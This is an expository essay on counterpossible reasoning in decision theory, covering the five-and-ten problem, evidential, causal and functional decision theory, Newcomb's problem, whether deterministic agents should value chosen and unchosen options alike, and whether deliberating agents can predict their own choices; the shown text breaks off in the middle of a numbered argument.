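# Counterpossible reasoning in decision procedures: should an agent treat the option it will choose and the options it will not choose alike?

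## Background: how a deterministic agent comes to consider impossible options

Counterpossible reasoning is reasoning about what would be the case if something impossible were true, such as seven being even. Logicians and philosophers of language study it for its own sake. It also arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, when the agent is a computer program or enough like one. A decision procedure is an algorithm that evaluates several options and outputs one of them. It is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output, so it can produce only one output on a given input. But to choose that output, it has to work out what every other output would lead to.

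### Five dollars or ten

The usual miniature example is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out as a pair of short programs. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money counts. Write A() for the output of the agent's program and U() for the number of dollars that results. U() is itself a program, the "universe", which returns 10 if A() = 10 and returns 5 if A() = 5. The agent has the source code of both programs, its own included. (This is less odd than it sounds. A technique called quining lets a program contain a complete description of itself.)

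The obvious design for the agent's program is to go through the options, estimate what each leads to, and pick the best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes this design before examining what it means.

```
for each option a in {5, 10}:
    value[a] = estimate of U(), supposing that A() = a
return the option with the greatest value
```

In the loop, the universe program returns 5 on the supposition that A() = 5, and 10 on the supposition that A() = 10. Because 10 is larger, the agent's program outputs 10.

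The difficulty lies in the supposing. A() = 10 is a fact about a computation, with the same standing as the fact that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make this comparison in *Functional Decision Theory*. They hold that there is no possible world in which the same decision function gives a different output on the same input, just as there is none in which that sum has a different total. If they are right, one of the two suppositions in the loop is impossible. The ten-dollar bill is the chosen option, the one the procedure outputs. The five-dollar bill is an unchosen option, one that the procedure evaluates but does not output.

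The claim is only that this algorithm cannot output 5 on this input. The machine running it could still hand over the wrong bill if a stray particle flipped a bit in its memory, and its owner could have installed a different program.

Randomizing does little to avoid the problem. In many games the best plan is to pick among several moves at random, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says that an optimal decision process is still deterministic. One way to see this is that a procedure that recommends tossing a coin outputs "toss a coin", and it would give the same output again on the same input.

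Many optimizers can evaluate options they won't choose without reasoning about impossibilities. Demski and Garrabrant contrast their agent with a man playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and it has a value for every input, including buttons nobody ever presses. The player can consult this function to learn what another button would do. Textbook decision theory, in which an agent maximizes f(a) over the available acts a, tends to assume a function of this kind.

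An agent that is part of its own environment has no such function f available. In the five-and-ten problem, U() takes no input. Its body contains A(), which has only one value, so U() is simply the number 10. This universe is simple enough that we can easily read it as a function u with u(5) = 5 and u(10) = 10, but U() as written is not that function. Asking what U() would be if A() were 5 therefore means asking about a fixed number while assuming that one of the facts that fix it is false.

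### Impossible, but open for all the agent knows

None of this stops the loop from running, because the program does not have its own output while it is still computing it. Similarly, someone who has not yet added 6288 and 1048 may say that the total could be 7336 or 7346. One of those totals is impossible, but both are open in the sense that nothing the person has worked out so far excludes either.

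In ordinary speech, the word "possible" covers both ideas, but either can hold without the other. A wrong total is impossible, yet it can be open to someone who hasn't done the sum. A man standing in sunshine knows that it isn't raining, so rain isn't open to him, even though it was possible in fact.

Uncertainty about facts that logic or computation already settles goes by the name of logical uncertainty. Ordinary uncertainty, about the weather or the next card, comes from missing information about the world, and observation cures it. A logically uncertain reasoner may lack no such information. As Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, put it, such a reasoner can know the laws of logic and the source code of a program and still not know what the program outputs. What is missing is the work of calculation. (To say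 that a program "knows" something is here just to say that it has stored or derived it.)

For the agent with the two bills, "A() = 5" is therefore open until the computation ends, and impossible throughout.

Some writers go further and hold that the feeling that one could choose otherwise is nothing more than this ignorance. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a forum post that its author published without endorsing, argues for this briefly. Suppose a subroutine could tell any decision algorithm its output in advance. A programmer could then write an algorithm that calls the subroutine and does the opposite of whatever it reports. The report would be wrong, so no such subroutine exists. The argument is sound, but it rules out only a predictor that works for every algorithm. As the post acknowledges, an algorithm that calls a subroutine and returns its answer has a perfectly predictable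 output.

### Conditionals with false and impossible antecedents

The estimates in the loop are conditionals. Briggs's *Conditionals* describes a conditional as a proposed scenario followed by a claim about what would happen in it. The part after "if" is the antecedent and the rest is the consequent. Almost everything that follows depends on which kind of conditional the procedure should use.

A *counterfactual* is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," said of a match that nobody struck. Despite the name, the supposition need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes a case in which it may well be true: if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. A doctor might say this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. This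 matters for deliberation because one of the suppositions in the agent's loop always turns out to be true.

A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) discusses the example "If gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal." Having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, so the antecedent could not have been true, though it breaks no law of logic. An arithmetical example is "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, then twice the sum would be 14,674."

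People seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones. Huang and Wen give a well-known pair about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and squaring the circle, a geometrical construction that mathematicians later proved impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both are true. The theory counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in the possible situations most like the actual one in which its antecedent holds, and as true by default if there are no such situations. Vacuism is the view that this verdict is correct, so that every counterpossible is true whatever its consequent.

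In an example closer to computing, Soares and Fallenstein consider the conditional that if P were equal to NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. They find it natural to say that this conditional would still be a good one even after someone proved that P and NP differ.

Read as a *material conditional*, "A implies C" means only "A is false or C is true", so it is true whenever A is false. "If the shop is open, I am a millionaire" is true in this sense whenever the shop is shut, and "If 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is even" is always true. Mathematicians routinely use the material conditional without trouble, but it doesn't help an agent evaluate options it won't take. Since the agent in fact takes the ten, "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000" are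 both true as material conditionals.

A *logical counterfactual* states what would follow if an algorithm had a given output, which may be one it does not have. Suppose a navigation program recommends the motorway. "If the program had returned the coast road for this journey, every driver relying on it would have arrived late" is a logical counterfactual, provided "the program" means the same program with the same data. So is "If the standard method of addition gave 7337 for 6288 + 1048, every sound calculator using that method would show 7337." A logical counterfactual is also a counterpossible if its antecedent names an output the algorithm does not have, but not if it names the actual output, since the antecedent is then true.

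### What it means to prove an output

The agent can fill in the estimates by looking for proofs, usually in Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under these axioms, every number has a next one, addition and multiplication follow their usual rules, and whatever holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next holds of all of them. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by the rules of logic, and a machine can check it line by line. A statement is "provable in Peano arithmetic" if such a proof of it exists.

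We can encode a program and each step of its run as numbers, which makes "A() = 10" a statement of arithmetic. Whenever a program halts, Peano arithmetic proves what its output is, because listing the steps of the run is enough for a proof.

The "if" in these proofs is the material conditional, which creates a complication. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that A() is not 5. Then it also proves both "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 0", and likewise for any other number. Logicians call the rule that anything follows from a contradiction the principle of explosion. In the version of the five-and-ten problem that Demski and Garrabrant analyse, the agent's program searches for proofs of this sort and, given enough time to search, takes the five.

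### Two ways to compute expected value

The other common way to fill in the estimates is with probabilities. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, which can be measured here in dollars. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that option. The two leading theories of choice differ on what "if" means in this definition.

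Evidential decision theory, or EDT, uses conditional probability. It ranks options by the evidence they give. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the agent should choose the act a with the greatest value of

E(U | A = a),

the utility one should expect on learning that the act is a. Spelled out over the possible states s of the world, this is the sum of P(s | a) × U(a, s). The probability of s given a is P(s and a) divided by P(a), and the ratio has no value when P(a) is zero.

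Causal decision theory, or CDT, ranks options by their effects. The agent should choose the act with the greatest value of

E(U(a)),

where U(a) is the utility that would result if something outside the model set the act to a. Sjölander computes it by deleting the equation that normally determines the act, putting a in its place, and letting only the consequences of the act change. An older formula, which Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print in 1978, is the sum of P(a > s) × U(a, s). Here "a > s" is the counterfactual "if the agent were to do a, s would obtain".

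The theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

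| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Under CDT, the choice has no effect on the contents, which are already in place. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both.

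Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the standard causal reply is that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which ranks options by what would follow if the agent's decision function output them. FDT therefore explicitly needs counterpossibles.

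### The question

All of these theories tell the agent to work through its options and compare them. In a deterministic procedure, the supposition that the agent takes an option is true for one option and impossible for the rest. With two bills on the table, one supposition is impossible; with a thousand options, 999 are. The procedure normally runs its loop to find out which supposition is true, so it cannot use the loop to sort them beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that was suitable for decision theory, and they acknowledged that a satisfactory general method might not exist. Yet a procedure that chooses by comparing options has to assign values to the impossible ones. Since only the option it will choose is possible, should the procedure evaluate that option differently from the others?

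## What treating options alike means, and the argument for it

A procedure could treat its options alike in at least three ways. The least demanding is to use a *uniform method*, applying the same rule to every option. A procedure that counts the money for one bill and rolls a die for the other does not use a uniform method.

*Invariance* is the stronger requirement that the value a procedure gives an option not depend on whether the procedure will choose it. For example, an agent that wants money will choose a five-dollar bill over a one, but not over a ten. Under invariance, the procedure values the five-dollar bill at 5 in both cases.

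One can also require the procedure to have no beliefs about its choice while it deliberates. It would then have no estimate of how likely it is to take the ten, and no proof that it will leave the five. This requirement restricts the procedure's beliefs, whereas a uniform method and invariance concern the values of options.

An agent can treat its options alike in any of these senses and still value them differently. Judges at a baking contest can taste every cake the same way, without knowing which will win, and then give the cakes different marks. Likewise, an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill can meet all three demands and value the ten at twice the five.

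When a procedure does not choose the five, the claim "the five would have had the same value if the procedure had chosen it" is itself a counterpossible. To define invariance without explaining one counterpossible by another, we can compare cases that can all occur. One way is to keep the option and its payoff but change the other options, for example by offering the five with a ten and then with a one. Another is to keep the problem and change the program.

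### One rule, different values

Using the same method to evaluate every option does not guarantee invariance. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program with three possible outputs, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. To evaluate an output, one searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of a statement such as "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3", where "if" is the material conditional, starting with the best outcome and working down.

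When this search is run on a program that only outputs Low, it assigns Med an outcome of 3, because Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med and so, by the principle of explosion, that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it returns Med as the best output. When the search is run on a program that always outputs Med, the antecedent "the program outputs Med" is true, so the only provable outcome is the real one, and Med gets 2.

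So Med is worth 3 in a program that does not choose it and 2 in a program that does, even though the rule is the same for every output and never mentions choosing. (Soares and Fallenstein add that the error disappears in the special case where the program under evaluation is the search itself.)

A uniform method is also easy to find. The rule "Give an option its payoff if the procedure will choose it, and 0 otherwise" applies to every option. A single rule can produce any assignment of values if it may contain cases, so anyone who thinks that equal treatment matters must require more than a uniform method.

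Treating options alike is also different from having no opinion about which one will be chosen. An agent may be 90% sure that it will take the ten and still value the five at exactly 5. Conversely, an agent's values may depend on its choice even when it has no forecast of that choice. For example, a driver who always ends up on the motorway may have no view about which road he will take today, yet the habit that makes him avoid the coast road may also make him judge it to be slower than it is.

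### The argument for invariance

The case for invariance rests on the order in which a decision procedure does its work.

1. A decision procedure evaluates its options before it selects one.
2. Its output depends on that evaluation.
3. If the value of an option depends on which option the procedure selects, the procedure needs its own output as an input to the evaluation.
4. So the procedure cannot have such a value at the time when it needs it.

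The computer scientist Gary Drescher illustrates the first two premises in the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* with a simulated world whose program settles in advance everything that will happen in it. An agent in this world can move one way and get some fruit, or move the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and goes for the fruit. Given the program, the fall could never occur, but the agent's reasoning about the fall ensures that it doesn't. An agent that refused to consider the fall because it was impossible would lose its reason for avoiding the cliff.

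Premise 3 is easiest to see in code. Suppose that a programmer writes the agent's valuation of the five as follows.

```
value(five) = 5 if A() = 5, otherwise 0
```

To find A(), the agent's program has to compare value(five) with value(ten). To find value(five), it has to run A(), which starts by computing value(five). The program keeps calling itself and never returns anything.

The closest argument to this one in the literature is in Yudkowsky (2009), *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which presents a forerunner of FDT. Yudkowsky uses an example from Drescher in which an agent has actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, each worth its number. The agent evaluates A7 and gets 7. Then it considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is sound, but A6 is worth 6.

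The mistake is to reason backwards from the choice to the evaluation that would have produced it. An onlooker who sees a reliable maximizer take A6 has good evidence that A6 was the best action available. The maximizer can't reason this way, because it would be using its choice as evidence for the values it is supposed to base that choice on. Yudkowsky's remedy is to cut the output off from everything that leads up to it, so that the agent considers what would follow from outputting A6 but infers nothing about why it would have output A6. Yudkowsky suggests that this cut may be needed to stop an infinite regress, in which a formula models its own output in order to decide that output.

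Premise 3 has two weaknesses. The first is that a value can depend on the output even if the procedure never consults the output, as happened with the proof search and the driver. The argument therefore excludes rules that take the output as an input, but it does not show that the values a procedure arrives at do not depend on the output.

The other is that a procedure doesn't have to know its output to use it. It can guess that it will make a certain choice, compute the values on that assumption, and check whether they support the choice.

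In some well-known theories, what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. Hare and Hedden (2015) call this feature Decision Dependence in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, describes a standard test case for CDT called Death in Damascus. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. She can stay at home or travel overnight to Aleppo, which would leave her exhausted.

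Suppose surviving is worth 100, a sleepless night is worth −1, and the book is always right. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she should be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89. But if this persuades her to flee, so that she becomes 90% sure of going to Aleppo, staying is worth 90 and fleeing 9. Nate Soares says in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) that a machine following the plain CDT formula here would crash or run forever. The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have devised versions of CDT that search for a point where beliefs and values agree.

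So a procedure can have values that depend on its choice, as long as it guesses the choice and checks the guess. The case for invariance now depends on how well guessing works.

### Guessing and checking with two bills

We call a choice *stable* if it has the highest value when the procedure computes the values assuming it will make that choice. In the five-and-ten problem, if the procedure values whichever bill it assumes it will take at its true payoff, we still have to decide what the other bill is worth.

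| Value of an unchosen option | Values if the procedure assumes it will take the five | Values if it assumes it will take the ten | Stable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | five 5, ten 0 | five 0, ten 10 | both |
| 100 | five 5, ten 100 | five 100, ten 10 | neither |
| its own payoff | five 5, ten 10 | five 5, ten 10 | the ten only |

A bill left on the table brings in no money, which is some reason to value it at 0, but doing so makes any guess about which bill will be taken come true. A procedure that starts from the assumption that it will take the five assigns 5 to the five and 0 to the ten. It therefore takes the five, and checking the choice against those values reveals no error.

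A value of 100 has the opposite effect. It could come from a rule that lets anything follow from a false supposition, so that "if I take the ten, I get $100" counts as true whenever the agent takes the five. If the procedure starts by assuming the agent takes the ten, it switches to the five, then back to the ten, and never settles.

When the procedure values each bill at its own payoff, the two middle columns are the same, so the guess makes no difference and only the ten is stable. The procedure therefore doesn't need to guess, and the difficulty in premise 3 does not arise.

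A procedure can get this problem right without invariance. Suppose it subtracts a dollar from the value of every option it assumes it won't choose. If it assumes it will take the $10, it values the $10 at $10 and the $5 at $4. If it assumes it will take the $5, it values the $5 at $5 and the $10 at $9, so only the $10 is a stable choice. But the discount can lead to the wrong choice when the payoffs differ by less than a dollar. If the options are $10.00 and $10.50, a procedure that assumes it will take the $10.00 values the $10.50 at $9.50 and keeps the smaller sum.

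Any such distortion fails for some pair of payoffs. Let g(x) be the value the procedure gives to an unchosen option that pays x, and take any two payoffs x and y, with x less than y. The better option is stable only if g(x) is at most y. This has to hold for every y above x, however close, so g(x) can't be more than x. The worse option is unstable only if g(y) is greater than x. This has to hold for every x below y, so g(y) can't be less than y. The procedure must therefore value an unchosen option at exactly its payoff, so g(x) = x. If all payoffs are in whole dollars, errors of less than a dollar don't change which option is stable, but a procedure that works for any two sums of money has to satisfy invariance.

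Moral philosophers have discussed a related principle, and some of them accept violations of it. Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, states a version due to Erik Carlson, on which an act's moral status does not depend on which of the available acts the person performs. Gustafsson then describes someone choosing between investment banking and voluntary work. He is selfish, will go into banking, and will do little good with his money, an outcome worth 1. Voluntary work would have been worth 2. But if he had chosen voluntary work, he would have been a more generous person, and a generous person with a banker's income would do good worth 3. If an act is wrong whenever an alternative has a better outcome, then whichever option he chooses is wrong, so no choice is stable, as in the 100 row of the table.

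Gustafsson objects to the lack of any stable choice. He thinks a change in moral status need not be very worrying as long as some act would not be wrong if one performed it. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of normative invariance*, argues that it isn't paradoxical in itself for an act's status to depend on whether someone performs it.

They may well be right about ethics, but that need not help a decision procedure. A standard for judging acts can take account of what the person did because it can be applied afterwards, whereas a procedure needs its values before it chooses. A procedure also needs more than the existence of a stable choice, because when unchosen options are worth 0, there are two stable choices, and one of them is to take the five.

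But the banker example shows a limit of the argument. With two bills, each option has an obvious payoff of its own. A career in banking is worth 1 to the world if the banker is selfish and 3 if he is generous, and invariance doesn't settle which figure to use, only that it must be the same whether or not he chooses banking.

### Discarding the contaminated worlds

Only the supposition about the chosen option is free of contradiction, and those who reject equal treatment can point to this difference. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* applies this to an AI that can either cooperate with a copy of itself or defect. The commenter argues that if we already know the AI defects, a sentence that begins "if you had cooperated" assumes a contradiction, and that anything follows from it.

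The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that mathematicians routinely reason from impossible suppositions, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction, and that they accept whatever follows. If an FDT agent reasons about its outputs in the same way, and FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then on the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty but would also contain a million dollars, because anything follows from a contradiction.

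Jack Thompson's *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative blog post, is an attempt to turn this objection into a method. Thompson thinks that the method probably won't work, but it is the clearest proposal for treating chosen and unchosen options differently. It runs as follows:

1. We can prove anything whatever only in worlds where we suppose that FDT recommends something it does not in fact recommend.
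2. So if FDT recommends one-boxing and we suppose that it recommends two-boxing, we can prove anything in that world, including 0 = 1. The world is "contaminated".
3. If we suppose that FDT recommends one-boxing, which it does, we cannot prove a contradiction. The world is "clean".
4. So if we can identify the contaminated worlds and throw them out, only the actions that FDT really recommends are left.

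Using contradictions in this way has a precedent in logic. Logicians show that a system of axioms is consistent by finding a single formula that the axioms do not prove, since an inconsistent system proves every formula. Thompson takes the technique from a popular book on Gödel's theorem by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Their example is the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Every axiom of this logic is true whatever its letters stand for, and the rules of inference preserve this property. A formula without the property is therefore unprovable, so the logic is consistent.

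Thompson lists several obstacles to doing the same for decisions. FDT has no axioms yet, failing to find a contradiction does not prove there is none, and Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit what such a search could achieve. Suppose, generously, that we overcome all of these and have a perfect detector of contaminated worlds.

If a program consists of the single instruction "return 10", the supposition that it outputs 5 contradicts what can be proved about it in arithmetic, so the detector rejects that world and keeps the one where the program outputs 10. For the program "return 5", the detector rejects 10 and keeps 5. It identifies both outputs correctly without considering how much money each one earns, and it would be just as accurate about a program whose choice was disastrous for its owner.

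Putting the detector inside the agent doesn't help. The agent would then be a program that discards whichever output leads to a contradiction and returns the other. Whether its search ever ends would depend on the details, but its text contains nothing about payoffs. If we swap the prizes, so that outputting 5 brings $10 and outputting 10 brings $5, the text stays the same, and so does the output, if there is one. The program therefore can't return the better-paying output both before and after the swap.

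Thompson intended the method for FDT, which does take account of payoffs. But FDT ranks outputs by what would follow from each. If the agent can already tell what would follow from two-boxing, it can finish the ranking and doesn't need a detector. If it can't, FDT has not yet recommended anything, so there is no recommendation for the detector to find. Determining which world is clean therefore requires the values that Thompson hoped to do without.

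The asymmetry between the options is therefore real, but only someone who has the result of the computation can use it. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 attack on FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT by pointing out that an agent still working out what each action would lead to does not yet know which one it will take.

### Making bad outcomes contradictory

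Soares accepts that unchosen options are contradictory but draws the opposite conclusion from Thompson's. In the MIRI exchange, Soares says that any deterministic algorithm that reasons about what it should do must imagine some impossibilities. This is how choosing works, not a defect. A programmer writes a loop that models what would follow from each action and outputs the best, which makes it contradictory for the program to output anything worse. Similarly, we write a tax program so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is the way that fills in the tax return.

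If the procedure is deterministic, a bad outcome that the agent rejects was contradictory from the start, but it is contradictory because of how the procedure evaluates it. So Thompson's detector comes too late, because it looks for a contradiction that the evaluation is supposed to produce.

Soares's most detailed example is a case of blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter in only two cases: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives. Under EDT she should pay, since among people who get the letter, those who pay have no termites.

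Soares considers four combinations, with and without a letter and with and without termites. An agent who would pay gets a letter only when her house has no termites, and an agent who would refuse gets one only when it does. Her decision determines which combinations are consistent, but it doesn't affect whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, paying costs her an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, and refusing costs her $100,000. She should therefore refuse, which makes it contradictory for her to get a letter when there are no termites. To reach this conclusion, she has to calculate what would happen if she paid, even though her paying is impossible given that she will refuse.

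Taken alone, this view supports only a uniform method, not invariance. The procedure must run every option through the same loop, including those that will turn out to be impossible. Every deterministic procedure makes its unchosen options contradictory, whatever their merits. For example, the program "return 5" makes it contradictory to take the ten. To make the *bad* outcomes contradictory, a procedure needs the right values. Soares makes a similar point: "The question at hand is which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine".

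Another of Soares's examples does favour invariance. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of striking its brain and making it do the opposite of what it would normally do, in which case it will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. An agent that follows EDT reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been hit, for a net loss of $900. It therefore prefers the $1, which makes its belief about itself true.

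Under EDT, the values change if we change the agent's habit. Suppose that the agent normally takes the $100, and knows that it takes the $1 only when a ray hits it. Then the $1 is worth 1 − 1,000 = −$999 and the $100 is worth $100. Each habit confirms itself, as in the first row of the table, although EDT applies the same rule to both sums. Under CDT or FDT, the $100 is worth $99 more than the $1 whichever the agent is going to take, because its choice has no effect on cosmic rays. If someone tells an agent that follows CDT or FDT that it takes the $100 only when a ray hits it, it still takes the $100, and the statement turns out to be false. Soares says that CDT and FDT make the poor outcome impossible here, and that EDT differs because it uses correlation where it should use dependence.

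But Soares also holds that an agent following CDT imagines the wrong impossibilities in Death in Damascus, where the woman considers escaping from Death. Invariance isn't always enough to decide such disputes. In Newcomb's problem, under CDT, the probability that the opaque box is full may vary with what the agent expects to do, but taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. Under FDT, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. Neither difference depends on which option the agent will choose.

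## Whether an agent may predict its own choice

The argument for invariance relied on the fact that a procedure doesn't have its output while it is still evaluating its options. But it may have a very good forecast of that output, based on a record of a thousand earlier runs or on what a reliable source has told it. Several philosophers hold that nobody can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. If they are right, no deliberating agent has any view about which option it will take, however it evaluates them.

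The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that the agent gives them no probability at all. On the strong thesis, a diner deciding between red and white wine has no *credence*, or degree of belief, that she will order the red. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find such credences absurd. Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he does not find them absurd.

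### Being certain of one's choice

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, requires every option to be compatible with everything the agent fully believes. If a diner is certain that she won't order the white wine, then on Levi's view ordering it is not one of her options, even though she may still have the power to do so.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can already know what she will choose and still have to decide. For the purpose of deciding, an outcome is open if it depends on the decision, whether or not one already knows the result. Suppose a woman has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness, and nothing she does will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide. Now suppose her best friend is sure that she will adopt a certain child, and she trusts the friend so completely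 that she is sure too. She still has to decide, because she hasn't yet come to see the reasons as the friend expects her to. If certainty ruled out deciding, she would first have to put the friend's word out of her mind. Hieronymi finds this backwards, since the woman's trust in her friend can only grow as she comes round to the adoption.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, defines ability in a way that supports Hieronymi. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. A hiker at a fork can therefore go left even if he and everyone else know that he will go right. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter can't go up, because no decision would make him rise.

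Certainty can still do harm to a program that uses the material conditional, because anything then follows about an option it is certain it won't take. The woman in Hieronymi's example runs no such risk, because she doesn't reason in this way about not adopting. Ignorance of one's own output therefore looks like a precaution that some methods of evaluation need, not a condition of choosing. (The chicken rule, for agents that evaluate options by proof, enforces such ignorance.)

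The economist Itzhak Gilboa asks whether a free choice can be known at all. In a passage quoted in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020), he prefers models in which nobody has beliefs about a choice while making it, but concedes that people know they won't choose to jump out of the window tomorrow. He therefore treats tomorrow's chooser as a different agent of the same person, and excludes beliefs only within a single "atom of decision". But a man deciding right now between the stairs and the lift knows just as well that he won't jump. Gilboa could reply, as Levi would, that jumping isn't one of the man's options. That reply doesn't work for a decision procedure, because if its loop evaluates jumping, then jumping is an option, however predictable the result.

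### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains. If someone would pay at most 70 cents for the bet and would sell it for no less than that, her credence in rain is 70%. Spohn argues that bets cannot measure a person's credences about her own acts. He assumes that a credence is a betting rate, the price of a fair bet divided by its prize. He observes that whether someone accepts a bet on her own act depends only on how much she stands to gain.

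Suppose someone offers the agent with the two bills a bet that costs $12 and pays $18 if it takes the five. The net gain is $6, so the agent should accept, because betting and taking the five leaves it with $11, more than it would get by taking the ten. A bet that costs $6 and pays $9 has the same odds, but the agent should refuse it, because the gain is only $3 and it would finish with $8. No ratio of price to prize separates the bets the agent should accept from those it should refuse, so it has no betting rate for taking the five and, on Spohn's assumption, no credence that it will.

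Rabinowicz finds that this argument tacitly assumes the agent is certain it will take the five once it has bet on doing so. Otherwise, it might fear that it would pay the $12, take the ten and lose $2 overall. The agent can have this certainty only if it is certain that it will act rationally. If it can also work out which act is rational, it is then certain of its choice. The weak thesis rules out such certainty, so Spohn can hardly rely on it to establish the strong thesis.

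Rabinowicz also shows that the argument does not need the premise. Offering a bet on an act makes the act more likely, so the bet can't measure how likely the act was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody has a betting rate for the options she is deciding between, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek also denies that credences are always betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake.

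Rabinowicz describes a wager that would not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on its own act at a fixed price, and the other party decides later which it must do. If the agent has no idea which the other party will choose, the wager gives it no reason to act either way. Suppose the bet pays $10 if the agent performs the act, and the price is $9. An agent that is 90% sure it will perform the act breaks even on average as buyer or seller, while one that is 80% sure would lose a dollar on average as buyer. An agent that guards against the worse of the two roles accepts only if the price matches its credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so uncertain about what the other party will ask, so the wager is not a practical way to measure credences. But it shows that an agent's credence about its own act can affect which bets it accepts.

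Levi's own argument treats the act and the bet as a single choice:

1. A credence is a betting rate.
2. An agent prefers the ten to the five, and someone offers it a bet that pays $1 if it takes the ten. At any price up to $1, buying the bet and taking the ten is at least as good as anything else it can do.
3. So its betting rate for taking the ten is 1, and it is certain that it will take the ten.
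4. By the weak thesis, the five is then not available.
5. So the best option is the only one available, and the principle "choose the best" rules nothing out.

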